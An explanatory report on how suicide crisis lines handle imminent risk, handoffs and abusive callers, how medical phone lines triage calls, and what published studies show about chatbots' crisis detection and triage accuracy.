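The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022, revised June 2024) sets out what counsellors do if the assessment shows imminent risk. They begin with **active engagement**, deliberately building enough trust for the person to take part in keeping themselves safe. They then turn to the **least invasive intervention** that would work, such as having a friend stay the night or a mobile crisis team of mental-health workers visit.

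Counsellors may call the emergency services without a person's consent only as a last resort, when a suicide attempt is already in progress or when the person is at imminent risk and, despite the counsellor's efforts, is unwilling or unable to do anything to reduce it. Refusing every suggestion does not by itself justify sending anyone if the person has no intention of acting soon.

Once a case meets the conditions, the counsellor must request help whether or not the caller agrees. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper for Vibrant, traces the Lifeline's guidelines for imminent risk to a finding about an earlier American network. Researchers who listened in on that network in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was under way, and the helpers sent emergency services in only six. The Lifeline finished introducing its first national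 policy on imminent risk in 2012, according to Draper and Murphy's *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*.

A supervisor must be available at all hours. Ideally, the counsellor gets a supervisor's approval before requesting a dispatch, but under the national policy each centre decides when consultation is required. A supervisor must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive would have worked. The centre must also try to confirm that the responders reached the person.

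### How often it happens

Drapeau's white paper includes figures from 38 centres that answered 336,894 calls between October 2020 and September 2021, before the 988 number existed.

| Outcome recorded by the centre | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Caller at imminent risk | 10,665 | 3.2% |
| Rescue sent with consent | 2,705 | 0.8% |
| Rescue sent without consent | 2,258 | 0.7% |
| Rescue sent, person not found | 607 | 0.2% |
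| No rescue needed because the risk fell | 46,090 | 13.7% |

About one caller in 150 had help sent without their agreement. For callers at imminent risk, the rate was about one in five. The second figure is approximate because centres counted rescues and imminent-risk calls separately and may not have used the categories in the same way. "Rescue" could also mean sending a mobile crisis team, so both figures include more than police visits.

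The 988 Lifeline tells the public that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services and that more than half of those dispatches have the caller's consent, which fits the figures above. In a larger set of centres that Drapeau also reports, with almost two million calls up to 2023, the overall rate was 2.0%, and 51% of the rescues were voluntary, excluding cases where responders could not find the person. When a relative or friend called about somebody else, involuntary rescues were more common than voluntary ones (493 compared with 334 in the 38 centres).

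Averages also hide large differences between centres. In a 2007 sample of four, one centre sent emergency services in response to 0.5% of calls and another to 8.5%. Differences in who called may explain some of that gap, but a caller's chance of a police visit should not depend so heavily on which centre answers.

### The dispute over involuntary rescue

Critics object to intervening without consent, however rarely it happens. *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) makes their case most fully, drawing on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a crisis. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that does not intervene without consent, paid for part of the work. Some participants described police violence, forced hospital stays, assault and lost jobs after an intervention, and said the experience made their suicidal thoughts worse. The sample is too small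 and selective to show how often these harms occur, but they are serious enough to carry a lot of weight even if they are uncommon.

The threat of rescue also affects people who are never rescued. Participants told Leigh and colleagues that they held back information or avoided hotlines altogether. One participant, who has constant suicidal thoughts, calls to stop them becoming dangerous, but finds that counsellors react to the word "suicide" as if they already were. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police and 40% were concerned that they would be forced to go to hospital.

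Leigh and colleagues also argue that counsellors cannot tell who needs rescuing. They cite a review of 50 years of research in which professionals' risk assessments predicted suicide no better than chance. Much of that research concerns prediction over months or years, which is harder than recognising that a caller has already begun an attempt. The objection is stronger for callers who have not yet acted. Drapeau, who directs research for the Lifeline, concedes that no study has tested whether its criteria of desire, intent and capability predict suicide in the short term.

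A heavy workload may worsen decisions about calling emergency services. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, who used to direct a crisis line, told Mad in America that a counsellor who sees 40 calls waiting may ring 911 sooner to pick up the next one. Handovers to a service's own staff should become rarer when those staff are busy, but a police visit uses somebody else's time.

The Lifeline replied to its critics in a September 2024 statement explaining why its centres sometimes involve the police. It argues that most suicidal people are ambivalent to the end, and that someone who contacts a suicide prevention service has shown some wish to live. Severe distress also narrows a person's thinking until they can't see alternatives, and psychosis or intoxication can impair their judgement further. So refusing help at that moment may not reflect what the person wants overall. The Lifeline accepts much of the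 critics' evidence about harm, including the danger of police encounters for Black and disabled people, and now requires training on it.

Neither side denies that people could die as a result of its policy. The suicide researcher Emily Krebs, who worked on the report by Leigh and colleagues, told Mad in America that lines which act only with consent may lose some callers to suicide. She expects them to save more people overall, because more would dare to call. The Lifeline's published data don't show how often involuntary rescues or ordinary conversations save lives, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose one in 50 involuntary rescues prevents a death, and an ordinary conversation saves one caller in 1,000. At the rate in the 38 centres, 100,000 calls lead to about 670 involuntary rescues, which would save 13 people. A consent-only line would have to attract 13,000 extra callers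 to save as many.

Better data on what happens after a rescue would help settle the matter. Leigh and colleagues asked the federal agency behind 988 for such data in 2022 and 2023, but the partial answers they received in 2024 included nothing about emergency interventions. A study covered in PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* is good news for the service as a whole, but it can't show whether involuntary rescues contributed. On present evidence, the case for acting without consent is strong when an attempt is in progress and much weaker when a counsellor is predicting one.

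### Staying until someone else takes over

Crisis lines also connect people to services they want. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, the rules of a centre that answers texts and chats, describes a warm handoff. The counsellor asks for a phone number and explains that a supervisor will ring. The supervisor gets the person's consent, calls the other service, explains the situation and stays on the line until the person and the service are in contact. Meanwhile, the counsellor keeps the chat open if the person's phone allows it. The handoff takes two members of staff and requires the person to speak on the phone, which some people text a crisis line to avoid.

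With a plain referral, crisis line staff may never learn whether the person used the number. A handover can fail even when professionals are looking for the person. In the 38 centres, responders could not find the person in roughly one dispatch in nine. In the 2003–04 study, emergency services were sent to six callers, and only three of them had a helper who stayed on the line until the services arrived.

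These figures support the rule that somebody should check whether the handover worked. They can't show how many more people would reach a counsellor through a warm handoff than through a referral, because they don't compare the two. A proper test would assign similar callers to one method or the other, count how many spoke to the second service, and check how the callers were doing some weeks later.

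### Ending contact with abusive and frequent callers

Some people contact crisis lines to harass the staff or for sexual gratification, and others write so often that they take up a large share of the service. The Minnesota centre has separate rules for the two groups, but in both cases the counsellor must assess the person's safety before imposing any limit, even on someone with a record of abuse.

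When a person seems abusive, the counsellor tells the supervisor and tries to judge what the person means. Young people may swear without meaning to offend, and a graphic sexual account may be a description of abuse. If the behaviour is aimed at the counsellor, the counsellor names it, explains what the line is for and warns that the conversation will end unless the behaviour stops. The counsellor can close the chat if the person continues after the warning or makes a threat, or if a supervisor decides that the contact is harming the counsellor or the centre. The closing message gives the reason.

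Under the rules, a manager may set a time limit for individual frequent callers, such as 45 minutes. The counsellor tells the person about the limit. When the time is up, if the person doesn't need emergency help, the counsellor explains that the conversation is ending and invites them to come back if things get worse. The centre does not block people, so anyone can write again and will get a new safety assessment.

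Staff wellbeing is a legitimate reason to end a conversation, but only after someone has checked that the other person is safe. Anthropic's instructions to Claude also put safety before wellbeing.

The centre remains responsible for someone who leaves a conversation suddenly. If a chat with a person at risk breaks off before the safety plan is settled, the counsellor phones them up to twice within a minute. If nobody answers, the supervisor reads the transcript and decides whether to send someone. The centre also offers a follow-up call or text, normally one to three days later, to people who had suicidal thoughts at the time of contact or in the day before.

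### What a chatbot can borrow

A chatbot can follow much of this procedure because it consists of things to say. It can ask directly about suicide, help with a safety plan, check for imminent risk before ending an abusive conversation, give a warning before it closes a chat and explain how to come back. The Lifeline asks everyone about suicide, but a chatbot has less reason to. The Lifeline's guide justifies the question on the grounds that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service, which is not true of someone asking a chatbot for a letter to a landlord.

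Crisis counsellors depend on the support and authority of others for the riskier steps. A volunteer who is unsure can ask a supervisor who is already watching the conversation. A chatbot usually has to act on its own assessment, and a second program checking the text may misread it in the same way. At Crisis Text Line, a person with a low score waits longer but still reaches someone who will ask about suicide, whereas if a chatbot's classifier gives a user a low score, there may be no later step at which anyone asks.

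A centre's duty of care also continues after the conversation. If the Minnesota centre learns that someone has died by suicide within a week of contacting it, the centre must notify the state health department within 48 hours, and Vibrant reviews the case. Unless a chatbot company sets up something similar, it may never find out which of the conversations it closed were followed by harm.

Finally, a crisis line can send help. Crisis Text Line uses the texter's number and phone carrier to find the right 911 centre, whereas a chatbot company may have only an email address and a rough location. Bringing in a relative or a human counsellor can partly make up for this. But if the tenant says he has a plan and then closes the window, a chatbot without those arrangements can only wait for him to return. It should therefore give him the crisis line's number as soon as he mentions suicide, rather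 than in a closing message he may never see.

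## How medical phone lines and apps choose a level of care

Crisis counsellors listen mainly for one danger, but a medical phone line handles anything from a splinter to a stroke. Usually without seeing the patient, its staff must decide within minutes who needs an ambulance and who can stay at home. Many people now use chatbots to help decide what care they need. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

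### Asking about the worst first

NHS Pathways is the software used by 111, England's phone line for urgent medical problems. NHS England's *NHS Pathways* lists 999 emergency calls among the software's other uses. The health adviser who answers a 111 call usually has no clinical qualification and works through questions that the software supplies.

NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains that these questions follow a clinical hierarchy, so the adviser asks about life-threatening symptoms early in the call and less urgent ones later. Every route through the questions ends in a **disposition**, which names a level of care and a time limit, such as seeing a doctor within six hours. A disposition is not a diagnosis, so the adviser only needs to know whether a chest pain could be dangerous enough to need an ambulance, not whether it comes from the heart or a pulled muscle.

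Nurses in many American and Canadian call centres use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which work similarly. The doctors Barton Schmitt and David Thompson wrote a separate protocol for each common symptom, with versions for children and adults. The nurse picks the one that fits the main complaint and goes down a list of questions grouped by urgency, and the first "yes" determines the level of care. Unlike a 111 adviser, the nurse can use clinical judgement to send someone to more urgent care than the protocol's result.

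The questions run from most to least urgent, so the nurse can stop at the first "yes", since no later answer could raise the level of care. A call about a heart attack may need only a few questions, while a call about a cold needs many. The NHS tells people who use 111 online that the more questions they get, the less serious the problem is likely to be.

A rule that acts on a single "yes" also produces false alarms. Suppose a protocol has 20 questions, and callers with nothing seriously wrong mistakenly answer "yes" to each one 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 18% of these callers (1 − 0.99²⁰) will be directed to a higher level of care than they need. That may be acceptable, since a missed emergency is usually much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

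### Where the questions stop

Suppose a father rings 111 at nine in the evening because his two-year-old daughter has a temperature of 39.5°C. He can't use 111 online for her because it covers only people aged five and over. The table gives an invented, much simplified protocol for his call.

| Step | The adviser asks | Disposition if yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is she struggling to breathe, blue around the lips, having a fit or impossible to wake? | Ambulance now |
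| 2 | Does she have a stiff neck, or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure? | Emergency department now |
| 3 | Has she gone more than eight hours without passing urine? | See a doctor within two hours |
| 4 | Has the fever lasted five days or more? | See a doctor within 24 hours |
| – | No to everything | Care at home, with advice |

The father answers no to the first two questions. At the third, he says her nappy has been dry since late morning. The adviser stops there, without asking how long the fever has lasted, because the answer couldn't make the case less urgent.

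The transfer happens at this point. HealthHero's *NHS 111 Frequently Asked Questions* says 111 can arrange appointments at GP surgeries and urgent treatment centres, so the adviser can book a time instead of giving the father another number to ring. If he had said yes at step 1, the adviser would have sent an ambulance without asking the remaining questions.

The main weakness is a wrong "no" to an early question. If the father mistakes laboured breathing for ordinary feverish panting, none of the later questions will lead the adviser to check it again. A nurse who can hear the child may notice the mistake, but a chatbot that receives only typed answers can't.

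### Telling the caller when to ring back

The girl may get worse before her appointment, or the disposition may be wrong. NHS Digital points out that NHS Pathways assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call. A good call therefore ends with **safety-netting**, which means telling the caller which changes should prompt them to ring back or go to hospital. The adviser might tell the father to dial 999 if his daughter becomes hard to wake, and to ring 111 again if she vomits everything she drinks.

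The instruction is useful only if it includes a change the caller can recognise, what to do if it happens, and how soon to do it. A caller who hears only "Come back if you're worried" has to decide which changes need care and how urgently.

A chatbot can end a conversation in the same way, by telling the user what to watch for and what to do if it happens, even when the problem isn't medical. It might tell a tenant to ring the advice service the same day if a court letter arrives, and to ring the court directly if no adviser has called back by Thursday noon. This only works if the user can return, so it fails if the chatbot closes the chat and blocks new ones. It also relies on the user to notice the change, which someone who is confused, drunk or suicidal may be unable to do. In those cases, it is safer to have a relative keep watch or the service make a follow-up call.

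### How often nurses and doctors misjudge a call

Published error rates for telephone triage vary widely. *Factors associated with undertriage* reports under-triage in 1.3% of the callers whom one service had told to go to hospital, and cites earlier figures of 10% from a review and 0.04% from Copenhagen. Services use different protocols and definitions of under-triage.

Measured safety also depends on which callers are studied. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a review of out-of-hours services in which triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with urgent problems and 46% in studies of high-risk groups. Since most callers aren't in danger, a service can triage nearly all callers safely and still mishandle many of the serious cases.

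*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compares nurses and general practitioners more directly. Twenty-four doctors listened to 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish out-of-hours services and graded them, including on whether the caller got suitable safety-netting advice. The nurses had to use decision software, and the general practitioners had none.

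| Who took the call | Under-triage | Over-triage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses with software | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4 min 44 s |
| General practitioners | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2 min 57 s |
| Doctors from other specialties | 6.1% | 8.2% | 4 min 1 s |

Per 1,000 calls, the nurses under-triaged 36 fewer people than the general practitioners and over-triaged 48 more. Leaving aside the longer calls, the nurses did better overall if one under-triage does more harm than about one and a third over-triages, which seems very likely. The comparison is limited because the two services covered different regions and the graders judged recordings without knowing what later happened to the patients. The graders also tended to favour their own kind of doctor, and none of them was a nurse.

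### Symptom checkers and early language models

Symptom checkers, such as 111 online and the commercial app Ada, are websites and apps that ask about symptoms and recommend a level of care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well symptom checkers, language models and untrained people choose a level of care. The accuracy of individual symptom checkers ranged from 11.5% to 90%.

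| Correct level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency, needs a doctor | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Care at home | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models in these studies, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The models told almost everyone to see a doctor. A program that always gave that advice would score 100% in the middle row and zero in the other two, so 94.1% is unimpressive. Most of the studies used invented, clear-cut cases, which are easier to assess than what people actually type into these tools.

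### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. More than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT health questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

The first independent safety test appeared in *Nature Medicine* the following month. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. The team collected 960 replies by running every case under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms and whether the patient had insurance.

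AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had difficulty judging how long a patient could wait. The over-triage was fairly mild. Healthcare Brew (2026) notes that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room, and mostly told people who could have rested at home to do something like book an appointment.

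The researchers also checked the banner meant to direct users at high risk of suicide to the 988 Lifeline. It appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the user described a specific plan for self-harm, which crisis counsellors treat as a sign of greater danger.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection has some force, because the test required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally have asked a question first.

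### What changed when others repeated it

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 52% under-triage rate. Only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as the sole correct answer: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health answered each of these four cases under 16 conditions, and 33 of the 64 replies under-triaged the patient. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so the under-triage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. Neither rate is much evidence of how ChatGPT Health handles other emergencies.

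They then gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case, the form of the answer or both. A doctor checked that the versions in patients' language kept the medical facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
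| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's language | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The answer format made a large difference to the results for emergencies but only a small difference elsewhere. All of the under-triage in the third row came from replies that graders rated one level too low, as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, a typical reply recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A four-letter scale can't record this kind of conditional advice, known as safety-netting. In about 60% of the free-text replies in this part of the study, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

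The effect can also go in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text replies and in none of the 25 replies where it had to pick a letter. The mismatch that the Mount Sinai team saw between explanation and advice may have had a similar cause.

A clinician who audited a sample of 23 replies rated 20 as safe and disagreed that the asthma case required the emergency department. This was one doctor and a small sample, but it suggests that part of the measured error was disagreement among doctors.

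The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to the product in their region. They tested only the kind of model that underlies it and didn't examine the crisis banners.

### Asking before advising

Most of a triage nurse's job is asking the right questions, and a single-message test can't measure whether a chatbot does this. CARE-Bench comes closer by revealing a patient's story in up to three stages and checking after each one whether the model asks for more information, recommends care at home, recommends a routine visit or sends the patient to urgent care. If a patient writes only "I feel dizzy", the model should ask a question. If the next message mentions weakness on one side, it should send the patient to emergency care.

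Hua and colleagues ran 11 models on 269 of these stages. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models scored between 46.9 and 63.4 out of 100 on a measure that gives the four actions equal weight. Their most common weakness was acting too soon. When they should have asked for more information, only 33.5% of replies clearly did so. The instruction to be action-oriented may have discouraged questions, but without any instruction, ten of the 11 models did worse overall.

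Some replies did ask the question, but only after a lot of other text. ChatGPT advised the dizzy user to sit down and sip water, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911 and a paragraph of possible causes. It asked for the information it needed only after all of that, and a dizzy person may not read that far.

The benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the models' replies. A doctoral student in public health screened the flagged cases, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement, so the "right" action is less authoritative than if a panel of experienced triage nurses had reviewed the cases.

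Emergency referrals are one of the seven themes in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this theme checks whether a model recognises an urgent situation and recommends suitable care, and that it counts both needless escalation and missed emergencies as mistakes. The overall score also covers very different skills, such as summarising medical notes, so a model could do well on HealthBench and still be bad at telling people when to go to hospital.

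A chatbot could also hand over to a human whenever it is unsure, but it would need a usable measure of its own uncertainty. Chatbots' own confidence ratings don't provide one. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of these ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Consistency isn't a usable measure either. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) made a model's answers more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged urgent symptoms.

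Probabilities from a more specialised model look more promising. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 "decision models", which assign a probability to each level of care instead of writing a reply. The best were right on only 72.1% of synthetic cases, too few to replace a triage system. They were more useful as an early filter. Given a few facts about the patient, the chief complaint and the answers about warning signs, the best model could determine for about half of users whether they had an emergency, at an error margin of 5%. The other half would go on to the remaining questions. This is a version of Chow's reject option in which the system asks more questions when its confidence is low, before it calls on a human.

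A chatbot can also follow a protocol that doctors have already written. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that picks one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association and talks the user through it. In simulated chats, it followed the chart correctly 99.1% of the time. Choosing the chart was harder, and the right one was among its top three suggestions in 95.3% of cases. If the chatbot picks the indigestion chart for someone having a heart attack, it can follow the chart correctly and still give the wrong advice.

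### What people do with the advice

Correct advice helps only if people act on it. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave each of 600 people in Germany a description of real symptoms and asked whether they would call an ambulance or go to an emergency room, see a doctor, or treat the problem themselves. Participants then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT and answered again.

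| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Care at home | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's decisions, but ChatGPT didn't. The difference came from cases that people could have treated at home, where ChatGPT made them more likely to see a doctor unnecessarily. Both groups got better at recognizing emergencies, but judging from the percentages, each group included only about 22 people with an emergency, too few to rule out chance.

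The trial took place in March 2024, and newer models may do better. Participants saw a finished page of advice about somebody else's symptoms and couldn't ask anything. Real use could go better, because the chatbot can ask questions, or worse, because a frightened person may leave out the most important symptom. In *2 Minute Medicine*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients seeking care for themselves, who were less uncertain after using a symptom-assessment platform and made more appropriate use of health services.

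In the German trial, 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's advice kept to their first decision. Interviews with another 24 people help explain why the rest changed theirs. Some interviewees distrusted generic replies that ignored details they had already given. Others felt overwhelmed by a long list of possible illnesses and decided to see a doctor quickly to end the uncertainty. One had been fairly sure the problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Kopka and colleagues suggest offering users who are still unsure a hotline where a medical professional can go over the recommendation with them.

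## Detecting a crisis and pointing the user to help

A general-purpose chatbot first has to detect the rare user who is in danger, because it mostly gets requests for recipes, essays and computer code. On a medical phone line, by contrast, everyone who calls has a health question.

### From a single message to a whole account

The simplest detectors read one message at a time. They work well on explicit statements such as "I want to kill myself" but badly on indirect ones. Saltz and Leibowicz describe two indirect signs: feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people. The tenant expressed neither, although events like an eviction raise the risk of suicide.

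Earlier messages can change the meaning of a later one. If the tenant asks who could take his dog, he may be moving to a flat that bans pets, but the question is more worrying after an hour of messages about having nothing left. In November 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists assessed how four leading chatbots handled mental-health conversations with teenagers. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the chatbots often missed warning signs spread across messages, or "breadcrumbs", because they processed each message separately.

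Some signs of a crisis appear only across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A model trained for safety work writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In its tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could affect several chats, and the user might not know why ChatGPT had become more cautious.

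### Classifier or chatbot

Either a separate classifier or the chatbot's own model can judge how serious the signs of a crisis are. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the company's detection systems for Claude look for users who may be thinking of suicide or self-harm, people who want to help someone else, and fiction about these subjects.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's main model to refer users to a helpline when they express suicidal intent. Classifiers then block replies that break the rules. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some content had got past the classifiers, usually because they had underestimated how serious it was.

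The main model has the advantage that it can ask the user a question. A persuasive user should have less effect on a classifier, because a classifier doesn't have to keep up a friendly conversation. The two are also likely to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both.

### What the user sees

After detecting a risk, a product can change the chatbot's reply, show a banner, switch to another model or impose a hard stop. The table compares the main companies' approaches. The rows for Llama, Grok and DeepSeek come from Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 survey, and the other rows include later changes.

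| Product | Response to signs of suicide or self-harm | Does the chat continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Supportive reply, plus a banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Supportive reply with a helpline, sometimes with a calming exercise or a switch of model | Yes |
| Gemini | Panel for contacting a crisis line with one touch, plus a reply that encourages the user to seek help | Apparently, since April 2026 |
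| Llama (Meta) | Depends on the app's developer, who can add Meta's classifier | Depends on the app |
| Grok (xAI) | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | No published policy | Unclear |

Claude's banner offers helplines for the user's country. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner can also offer a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko that takes about five minutes to fill in and requires no account. Users can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. If the tenant dismissed it at nine o'clock and became suicidal at ten, any new referral would have to come from Claude's reply.

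ChatGPT refers users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. In September 2025 OpenAI also began moving some chats with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI did this because the model applied safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm does the user little harm here, because the conversation continues.

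Gemini has changed the most. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz described it as redirecting users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Two months later, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a panel that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation. Google also promised helplines $30 million over three years to expand their capacity, which they may need because successful referrals increase demand.

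### Why most alarms are false

People in crisis make up such a small share of a chatbot's users that even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who are not in crisis. The estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.5 in every 1,000, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are illustrative. For 100,000 users, the results are:

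| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users, or about 12%, are at risk. In general, if a share b of users are at risk, and the classifier catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flagged users who are at risk is

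(r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

This share is the classifier's **precision**, and r is its **recall**. Even perfect recall would raise the precision only to 13%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 57%, so developers who want fewer mistaken alarms should concentrate on correctly classifying the 99,850 users who are not at risk.

A user's chance of triggering a false alarm also depends on how often the classifier runs. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and the mistakes were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless messages in a week would have a 63% chance of setting it off at least once.

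OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The 0.15% is uncertain because it leaves out people who hide their intentions or only hint at them, and it may include some who were never in danger. Even if the true share were 0.3%, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 21%, so most of its alarms would still be false.

A 12% chance that someone is suicidal is more than enough to justify a banner, but it is a poor basis for a hard stop. A hard stop would deny an answer to about seven people who were not at risk for each person who was. At the same error rate, a service with 700 million weekly users would produce about seven million false alarms a week, far too many for human reviewers to read.

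A direct question can separate many of the false alarms from the real cases. Suppose the chatbot asks all 1,134 flagged users whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and 80% of those at risk say yes, as do 2% of the others. Then 108 users at risk and 20 others say yes, so 84% of those who say yes are at risk. But 27 users at risk say no, so the chatbot should keep the helpline number visible to everyone who says no.

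### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Most published tests of crisis detection use invented messages. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental-health support. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their data.

Ash has two safeguards that run in parallel. The first is the conversational model, which Slingshot trained on psychotherapy data and which is meant to recognise a risk and give crisis resources itself. In the second, a fast classifier flags any message that might indicate suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks each flag. The classifier is designed for high recall and the language model for high precision, which is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem. If the language model confirms the risk, Ash shows a banner and monitors its own replies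 more strictly for up to five turns.

To look for cases that Ash's classifier had missed, the researchers had another language model, the judge, read every conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed conversations that only the judge had flagged. The judge had to flag a conversation at least once in the September batch, and at least three times in the December batch, for them to review it.

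| Number of conversations | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge flagged a possible risk | 576 | 224 |
| Ash's classifier flagged it too | 300 | 156 |
| Classifier missed it, and psychologists confirmed the risk | 45 | 35 |
| User got no crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model recognised their meaning and gave crisis resources.

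The three failures all involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the only sign of self-harm was an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone, but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash helped the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. The last two users may have received useful help, so counting how often a chatbot gives a helpline number is a crude way to measure safety.

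Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Excluding the 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk raises the rate to at least 0.56%. Among the remaining conversations, the classifier alone missed at least 15% of the real cases. The last two figures are minimums because nobody checked how many of the 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were false alarms.

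More importantly, nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that didn't meet the judge's threshold, so the audit would have missed any veiled reference to suicide that both the judge and the classifier missed. The audit also did not measure false alarms or check whether anyone used the resources. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which has an interest in a good result.

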